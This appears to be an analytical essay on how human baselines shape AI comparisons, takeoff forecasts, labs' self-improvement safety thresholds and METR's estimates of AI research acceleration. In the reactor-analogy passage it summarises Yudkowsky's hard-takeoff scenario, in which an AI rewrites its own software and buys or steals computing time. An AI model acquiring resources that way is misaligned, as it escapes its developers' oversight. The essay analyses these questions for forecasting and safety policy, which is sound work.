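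A client who gives the agent ten projects can expect about four acceptable results, but has to find out which four. That may take an hour for a logo and much longer for engineering drawings. A freelancer who used the agent could check its work and redo the failures, and would probably do better than both the agent and the original freelancer. The index omits this comparison because its human work is not updated after delivery. It also omits projects that depend on teamwork or on talking to the client during the work, which excludes much of what an organisation does.

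### Forecasting against trained teams

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools" (quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay). The proper test of this prediction is a forecasting contest between an AI and a trained team using such tools.

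The reply says the prediction is already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing forecasting contest called ForecastBench. The institute finds that language models have overtaken the median member of the public but remain about 20% behind superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. From the trend so far, it projects that the models will match superforecasters in mid-2027.

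ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.3², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In October 2025 the institute put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of about 28 and 32 percentage points.

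The human forecasts in that comparison are a fixed baseline from a single round in July 2024, and the institute adjusted the scores for question difficulty. The superforecasters could search the web, but the best language models they could have used were those of mid-2024. Many of the questions are about whether an economic or weather figure will rise, which has little to do with elections.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests closer to the one Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind. In the second quarter of 2025, it matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, and the professionals won by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. That summer, an AI system from the British company Mantic placed eighth among more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus tournament open to people, ahead of most of the amateurs.

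Both results are more than a year old, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. The trend clearly runs against the prediction, but the evidence that the reply cites does not refute it, because the median member of the public is not a trained team. Projections for such contests also change. In October 2025 the institute's best guess for parity with superforecasters was November 2026, several months earlier than the date in the reply. Faster progress in AI could move the date earlier again.

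Elections alone might take years to show whether an AI forecasts better than a team with tools. Suppose the AI's true advantage is 0.02 on the Brier score, the same size as the gap in 2025, and the difference between their scores on a single question typically varies by 0.15. The average difference over *n* independent questions then has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*, and the advantage is twice that error only when *n* reaches 225. At 50 suitable elections a year, that takes four and a half years. Both the AI and the team's tools will have changed several times by then.

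People may also forecast better with AI than without it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 991 participants an assistant built on GPT-4 and instructed to follow good forecasting practice. These participants' forecasts were about a quarter more accurate than those of a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts. An assistant designed to be overconfident helped nearly as much, which suggests that part of the benefit came from having something to test their thinking against. Most of the participants were not trained forecasters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a strong team would gain.

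### Persuading people against their interests

Kapoor and Narayanan made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They object to experiments in which people lose nothing by being persuaded, or give up only a small bonus, which goes to charity, since many people give to charity anyway.

That objection applies to the best-known result, the experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) that *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites. They arranged short online debates on topics such as whether students should wear uniforms. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. But the human debaters were ordinary online volunteers, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about school uniforms.

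In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed Claude's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than the human persuaders'. Claude was also more persuasive when the suggested answer was wrong and accepting it lost people money. This experiment is closer to real harm than the school-uniform debate because, as in most frauds, people lost money by following advice they believed served their interests. However, the sums were small and the human persuaders were not professional fraudsters.

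Professionals have been harder to beat. In a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared political messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by persuasion experts. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts' overall and more persuasive on some issues. Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had measured for campaign advertisements. Campaign teams with large budgets made those advertisements, so this is in part a comparison with organisations. But a trained canvasser would be a fairer comparison, because volunteers who discuss politics for several minutes pay far more attention than people who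 see a television advertisement.

AI has already matched trained people at changing opinions. But no ethical experiment could provide a good comparison of how well AI and trained people persuade someone to do something that seriously harms them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead cites people who harmed themselves or planned violence after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious evidence that chatbots can persuade people to do such things, but they can't show whether a trained person would have been less persuasive.

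The prediction is about skill in a single conversation, which may matter less than the number of conversations. A skilled swindler who calls 20 people a day and persuades one in ten finds two victims. A program that calls 100,000 people a day and persuades one in a hundred finds 1,000. Criminals can also rent the program, so people with tools gain this ability at the same time as any independent AI does.

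### What a human baseline should report

Readers often can't tell what the people in a comparison were allowed to do. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on tests in which AI answers questions about images. Only 49 of the reports give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit. Only one gives the screen resolution, which matters because people can't read small print in a picture if the screen blurs it.

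In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that used human baselines and drew up a checklist for future ones. It covers how researchers design the baseline, recruit people, run the test, and analyse and report the results. Researchers should decide in advance which population they want to compare the AI with, recruit enough people to represent it, and give both sides the same questions and instructions wherever possible. If the conditions have to differ, the report should state how.

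*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out similar requirements for developers who test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they had. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These details matter for safety because a model that outperforms a biologist without internet access may add nothing dangerous to what the biologist could find online, whereas a model that outperforms a biologist with a full laboratory library probably adds something dangerous.

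Readers can misunderstand a comparison even when its conditions are well reported. Nori and colleagues reported nearly everything on these lists, including the ban on search engines and their reasons for it, but "four times" still became the headline. The later study did more to prevent misunderstanding by testing doctors both with and without reference books, because readers could compare the two scores, 22% and 36%, and see how much the books mattered.

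### Centaur evaluations

According to *UpBench* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose that evaluators move from scoring an AI alone to "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve the tasks together. (Chess players used "centaur" for a person playing with an engine.) Developers work hard to improve scores on the leading tests. If those tests measure only how well a machine does a person's job without the person, developers have little reason to build machines that make people better at it.

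Testing models alone can rank them differently from testing them with a human user. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time by itself but states every answer with equal confidence. A doctor using it can't tell which answers to check, and the pair scores 78%. Model B is right only 75% of the time but marks its low-confidence answers. The doctor concentrates on those, and the pair scores 86%. A centaur evaluation, which scores the pair, would therefore reverse the order of an ordinary leaderboard and give developers a reason to make their models mark low-confidence answers too.

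Testing people is slow and expensive. If 20 people each do 500 half-hour tasks, the test takes 5,000 hours of work and, at $100 an hour, costs $500,000. The evaluators have to pay again for the next model, which may arrive within weeks. They also need new participants or new tasks each time, because people remember the answers. A model's score can also be misleading if a bad interface lowers it or unusually skilled participants raise it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that these difficulties can be overcome and that the need for AI that works with people outweighs them.

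A more basic objection is that a centaur score can hide how little the person contributes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that such a measure also credits people with every improvement in the AI. Centaur evaluations work well for choosing a hospital's tools, but to judge whether an AI has overtaken people, evaluators also need the AI's score when it works alone and a counterfactual baseline.

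*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a medical trial whose inexpensive design allows much of this comparison. Each doctor diagnosed five cases from memory, then reconsidered them with either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model called RaDaR. The internet-only group is essential because people may improve simply by looking at a case again. The difference between the two groups' final scores is what RaDaR adds to a doctor who already has a search engine. Running the model by itself on the same cases costs almost nothing and shows whether the doctor adds anything to the model. To include an organisation, researchers could also give the cases to a team of specialists, which would cost much more.

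## How the choice of baseline changes a takeoff forecast

A takeoff forecast depends on how quickly an AGI can do AI research compared with people. If the AGI is much faster, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Its apparent speed advantage depends on which tools the people have.

### The growth model and the crossover

Bostrom uses nearly the same growth model as Tomasik, in which an AI's intelligence *I* grows at a constant rate *c* while people build it and at the rate *kI* once it designs itself. Starting from *I*₀, intelligence grows linearly as *I*₀ + *ct* in the first case and exponentially as *I*₀*e*^(*kt*) in the second.

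Tomasik points out that steady human progress could stay ahead of slow exponential growth for a long time. Suppose AI is at 100 units, people add 10 units a year, and an AI that improved itself without them would grow by 5% a year. In the first year it would gain about 5 units, half of what people add. Its yearly gain would take about 14 years to reach 10 units, and its total would take about 25 years to catch up with the level people would have achieved by then.

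Tomasik's main objection, much like Naam's about Intel, is that people with computers already form such a loop, without explosive growth. He quotes Hanson's remark that computers made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks also got harder. If Tomasik is right, the second equation has long applied, with people inside the loop, and an AGI would change the size of *k*.

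Bostrom, who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely, accounts for rising difficulty by treating a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. He expects that effort to increase sharply after what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world do.

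In the combined equation for engineers who use the AI they have built, d*I*/d*t* = *c* + *kI*, the crossover comes when *kI* equals *c*. Growth is then 2*c*, twice what people would achieve by themselves. Growth rises smoothly through this point. If *I* starts at zero and growth takes three years to double from *c* to 2*c*, it takes another three years to double to 4*c*. A sudden change would need something the equation leaves out, such as a jump in *k*.

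The date of the crossover also depends on who gets credit for work that people and AI do together. OpenAI reports that its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If a day of the agents' work is worth a day of a person's, OpenAI has passed the crossover when the agents count as part of the system that is improving, but not when they count as the researchers' tools.

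AI as a whole could pass the crossover without any single AI doing so, if one AI contributes as little compared with the rest of the economy as Hall argued. Growth would still become extraordinarily fast. According to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Hanson has predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

### A worked example

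The size of the change in *k* depends on the baseline. Suppose unaided researchers make 1 unit of progress a year, researchers with the last tools available before AGI make 4, and an AGI makes 12. The AGI's progress multiplier is then 12 relative to unaided researchers and 3 relative to researchers with those tools.

The 12-fold figure measures how much research has sped up since people worked without these tools. It matters to institutions that still work at the old pace. If a government needs two years to write a safety rule, AI now advances by 24 units in that time, up from 2.

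The threefold figure measures what changes when the AGI arrives, and so how far its owner can get ahead of a rival who has everything else. After a year the owner has gained 12 units and the rival 4, so the rival is two years of its own work behind. A forecaster who assumed the rival had no tools would calculate a lead of 11 units and conclude that the rival needed 11 years to catch up. Tomasik suggests that the practical question about takeoff may be whether a few developers or society as a whole will control the outcome, and the threefold figure is the relevant one for that question.

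A threefold gain can still be abrupt. Suppose tools took six years to raise research output from 1 unit a year to 4, doubling it every three years. If the AGI then raises output to 12 overnight, it makes a gain that would have taken almost five years on the earlier trend. If that gain takes the AGI five years, it has only continued the trend.

It also matters whether the pace keeps rising afterwards. Tomasik cites Hanson's argument that faster minds would raise output once, but not necessarily its growth rate. An AGI that stays at 12 units a year makes 48 in four years, while one that uses its results to become 50% faster every year makes 12, 18, 27 and about 40, or roughly 97 in total. Neither multiplier can be used to predict which will happen, because both cover only the first year.

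### Christiano's case for gradual change

The second baseline in the example is high because good tools arrive before the AGI does. Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect this in 2018. Developers who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, with almost as much effect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that few transformative things should therefore appear without important forerunners. Christiano applies this to self-improvement too, since a weaker AI would improve itself more slowly. By the time an AGI arrives, weaker systems should already have sped up the world around it.

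Christiano turned this into a prediction about the economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expected it to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 19% before it reached 100%.

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff came from evolution. Chimpanzees are closely related to humans but have achieved nothing like what humans have. If an AI slightly short of AGI were as limited as a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless as a tool, and AGI would arrive in a world much like the one before it. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every system as useful as they can. Progress since then supports him, because models that still fall short of people in many ways already write software and prove theorems.

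Christiano's economic test could still fail. AI may speed up AI research long before it speeds up farming or construction, because a laboratory can use a new model immediately, while a builder still has to wait for concrete to set. Researchers' tools would then improve smoothly while overall economic growth stayed close to normal until very late. A later comment quoted in *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, puts the chance that the one-year doubling comes first at 40% to 50%, up from 30%. But most of that probability is on outcomes close to his dividing line, and he puts the chance of a far more sudden jump below 10%.

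Gradual change can also be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In the model it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. In a takeoff like that, using a baseline even one year out of date would greatly exaggerate what the newest system adds.

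### Amdahl's law and the last human step

Even if tools improve smoothly, the pace of research can jump when people leave the process. The reason is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share *p* of the original work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

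1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The formula also applies to a research project in which AI does the share *p* and people do the rest. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). If people keep 10% of the work, the project can become at most 10 times as fast, and if they keep 1%, the limit is 100 times.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
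|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |

If AI is 10 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10, but if AI is 1,000 times as fast, it rises from 91 to 1,000. If people still do a share *h* of the work and AI is *s* times as fast as they are, automating their share makes the project faster by a factor of 1 + *h*(*s* − 1). The jump is therefore larger the longer people stay in the process while AI gets faster.

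The invented figures in the worked example fit this formula. Suppose the last tools before AGI do 82% of the research at 12 times human speed, and people do the remaining 18%. Research then goes 4 times as fast as it did without tools. If the AGI does the remaining 18% as well, also at 12 times human speed, research goes 12 times as fast as it did without tools. This triples the pace, although the work that was already automated goes no faster.

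One answer to this, from Christiano's argument, is that the human share of the work can also shrink gradually. If people do 10% of the work one year, 5% the next and 2.5% the year after, and AI does its share in very little time, the pace of research roughly doubles each year. Much of the gain then comes while people are still doing some of the work. People can also spend more of their time on whatever the AI can't do, or change projects so that fewer steps need a person.

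Whether the human share shrinks gradually probably depends on why people are still involved. If they are involved because the AI lacks some skill, it will usually improve at that skill gradually, and people will hand over the work bit by bit. If a company's rules require a person to approve every experiment, the share could stay at a few per cent for years and then drop to zero when a manager changes the rules. Somebody who followed only the AI's test scores would have no warning of the resulting jump.

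### When computers and experiments keep the limit in place

The table's last row has no limit because it assumes that only thinking takes time. AI research also needs computers to run experiments on. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, of which they spend 60 thinking and programming and 40 waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does 50 of those 60 days' work 100 times as fast, the project takes 50.5 days: 10 days of human work, half a day of AI work and 40 days of waiting. If AI also does the last 10 days' work at that speed, the total falls to 40.6 days, so removing people makes the project only 24% faster. Without the waiting, removing them would make it more than 17 times as fast, because the time would fall from 10.5 days to 0.6.

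The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Tomasik quotes, argued in 2017 that bottlenecks like this would hold back self-improvement. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly argues that self-improvement does not lead to a fast takeoff, though it accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs.

However, if the AI learns to get the same information from experiments that are a tenth of the size and finish in a tenth of the time, the waiting time falls from 40 days to 4. The project would then take 14.5 days with people and 4.6 without them, so removing people would triple the pace after all. Better experimental methods would probably arrive gradually, but they would make the last human step matter more.

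Buying more computers helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Tomasik guesses that 10 to 50 times the funding would make AI research at least 10 times as fast. He also expects companies and armies to make huge investments before AI reaches human level, since they would see its value by then. If he is right, people with tools will have much of the extra hardware before an AGI arrives, so the baseline should include it.

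New chips take longer to obtain because somebody has to build the factories. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate why such delays matter, although he warns that he isn't arguing from the analogy. In 1942 the reactor doubled its output every two minutes. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, but about 0.6% of those were released late, and the reaction couldn't grow without them. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 by themselves, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

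An AI that can't improve until a new factory opens is slowed by the wait, much as a reactor is slowed when its chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. In Yudkowsky's scenario for a hard takeoff, the AI avoids the wait by rewriting its own software and by buying or stealing time on existing computers. This seems plausible for a while, since better software gets more out of the same chips. How far the AI could go this way depends on how many of the software improvements take large experiments to find, because a company that already uses all its chips for research would have to stop one experiment to start another.

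### Why laboratories date their baselines

AI companies' safety rules for AI that speeds up AI research mostly use fixed baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and promises to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

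OpenAI announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework, but it was still using these levels in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High.

Anthropic chose a longer period for its baseline. According to the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), the February version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant aggregate progress in AI capabilities. That threshold is usually harder to reach because of Amdahl's law. If half of a project's time is researchers'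 work and the other half is waiting for computers, doubling the researchers' productivity makes the project only a third faster.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also used a historical baseline: its first threshold for research was that AI had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates.

A baseline fixed at one date captures the cumulative gain from successive models. Suppose each new model makes a laboratory's researchers 1.4 times as fast as the previous model did, and a safety rule applies when a model makes them five times as fast. If the laboratory compares each model with the one before, the result is always 1.4 and the rule never applies. If it compares every model with the researchers of 2024, the fifth model reaches 5.4, which triggers the rule. The AGI in the worked example would likewise pass a fivefold threshold against unaided researchers but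 not against researchers with the latest tools.

A fixed baseline also suits the purpose of these rules. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and the risks they bring could appear faster than its staff can identify and deal with them. That danger depends on how fast research is going, regardless of who or what is responsible for the speed, and better research tools don't automatically make people better at supervising the research. A moving baseline would be better for judging whether one company was getting far ahead of its competitors, but these thresholds don't measure that.

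Dates also matter when the baseline is other AI systems. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for developers whose models are well behind the best, gives the leading models of early 2024 as an example of a limit below which a developer can use cheaper safety tests. If the limit were only "behind the best current models", a developer could keep using the cheaper tests on increasingly dangerous models, as long as its competitors' models were stronger.

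Including a date in a threshold doesn't make it easy to measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and offers no way to tell when progress in two different years is equivalent. It also calls the threshold too permissive, and proposes that developers halt when an independent body finds that AI can complete tasks that take people two months with a 50% success rate. This would be easier to check, but someone would still have to specify which tools the people use, since a task that takes two months without AI may take a week with it.

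The baseline's year also matters. Researchers in 2024 could already use language models to help them write code, so OpenAI's baseline for self-improvement includes some help from AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI counts a model as High if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. That novice has search engines and textbooks but no chatbot, so the help that earlier chatbots already provide still counts towards the threshold.

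## How much AI speeds up AI research

A safety threshold such as "twice the earlier pace" is useful only if someone can measure how fast research goes with AI and estimate how fast it would go without it. Several of the best-known attempts to do this come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR first studied software developers, because programming is a large part of AI research and developers can do the same kind of work with or without AI.

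### Two trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers submitted 246 jobs, such as bug fixes, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The jobs took about two hours each. For nearly every job, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other jobs they still had search engines and their usual software, so the baseline was a person with every tool except generative AI.

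The developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Machine learning experts had predicted a 38% reduction, and economics experts had predicted 39%.

Developers could have avoided the loss by ignoring the AI whenever it didn't help, but they evidently couldn't tell when that was. The conditions were also hard for the AI of the time, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models. The trial's more lasting lesson is that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up.

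METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported the results from more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, which makes the two groups about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the data for each group are also consistent with AI making tasks take up to 9% longer.

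METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

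A trial of AI tools can miss a large speedup if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the results will show no effect.

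METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than the one it measured. The problem will grow as the tools improve, because the people who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse to work without it. METR is considering higher pay, short intensive trials and fixed tasks that everyone has to do. These might bring back the missing developers and tasks, but they can't restore the developers' practice at working without AI. A programmer who has relied on agents for years may be slow without them, so a trial would partly measure lack of practice, and its baseline would be lower than what the same person could have done in 2022.

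### Why time saved overstates progress

Surveys avoid this difficulty by asking people to imagine working without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI changed the speed and value of their work. Angels Den, a start-up investment site, gives the median answers as 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, according to Clawdbytes (2026), perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate such gains.

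AI can increase the amount of work researchers do by more than it increases the value of that work, because people with AI take on different tasks, such as building interactive dashboards that would have taken far too long by hand. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 20 hours and spend the other 20 on dashboards and similar extras that would have taken 200 hours by hand. The researcher has now done work that would have taken 240 hours without AI, six times the usual amount. But if extras that take an hour by hand are only a tenth as valuable as an hour of normal work, the week's work is worth only 1.5 times as much as before.

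Estimates based on finished work can overstate how much AI speeds people up. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made seven METR staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their real gain. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex software would have needed for each change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days included changes that would have taken more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also calls its estimates an upper bound, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

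One person's extra output can also create more work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. A survey of individuals would miss much of this burden on the organisation.

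### From lines of code to research at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures about its own staff seem inconsistent. In a March 2026 survey, the median employee reported producing 4 times as much with AI. In the second quarter, the company's contributors merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Yet in April the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress.

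The survey figure is the least reliable of these. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence.

The code figure is more useful because it allows a rough estimate of how much research the extra code represents. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried this with a standard economic formula. Under this formula, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

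The speedup doesn't depend much on how well coding can replace other research work, because researchers rearrange their time. Kwa's model shows this with two cases in which researchers would produce eight times as much code. If agents make coding 23 times as fast and researchers then spend 17% of their time on it, research output grows by a factor of 2.75. If coding is 4.2 times as fast and takes up 95% of their time, output grows by a factor of 3.07.

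The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers seem to have written more lines for the same job when they had AI, perhaps 1.83 times as many, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase amounts to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Some of the code, like the dashboards, may also have little value. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

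Even if AI makes researchers 2.5 times as fast, that is compatible with Anthropic's statement about overall progress. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research and development is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is the researchers' speed and *C* is computing power. If researchers become 2.5 times as fast and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of about 1.66. For AI to double the pace in this way, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as fast.

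### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside team can avoid some of these problems by measuring how quickly the models improve rather than how busy the staff feel. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

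In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

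The comparison uses a fixed baseline period, when researchers already had language models and progress was unusually fast. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index grew about 1.9 times as fast as it had over the previous two years. If progress across all developers has since sped up by a further factor of 1.4, it is now about 2.7 times as fast as in 2022 to early 2024. METR's figure of about 2 therefore measures a recent change, not the total effect of AI on research.

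A faster pace of progress also does not show that AI caused it. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The best-fitting pattern had separate trends for reasoning (or "thinking") models and other models, with scores rising two to three times as fast for the reasoning models. Developers had also begun to use more computing power per answer and more training by trial and error. People could have introduced all of these changes without help from AI.

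METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Readers can't check the 80% guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's because its staff saw the redacted evidence, but much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

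Another important limit is that the finding covers "well-specified tasks". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier real-world work may be slower. News reports tended to leave this out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

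Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

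That threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress that it can plausibly attribute to AI. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement therefore doesn't confirm METR's measurement, but it means the company's precautions for a doubling can begin before anyone has established that one has happened.

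### Whether computing power limits the gain

If AI has roughly doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training, and AI researchers directly speed up only the methods. If each source normally provides half of the progress, progress in methods has to triple for the total to double while computing power grows as before, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

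Finding better methods also takes experiments. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast to double or triple it. As they use up the easiest ideas, they must work even faster to keep the same pace, so Cotra guesses that the required speedup may now be about 10 times.

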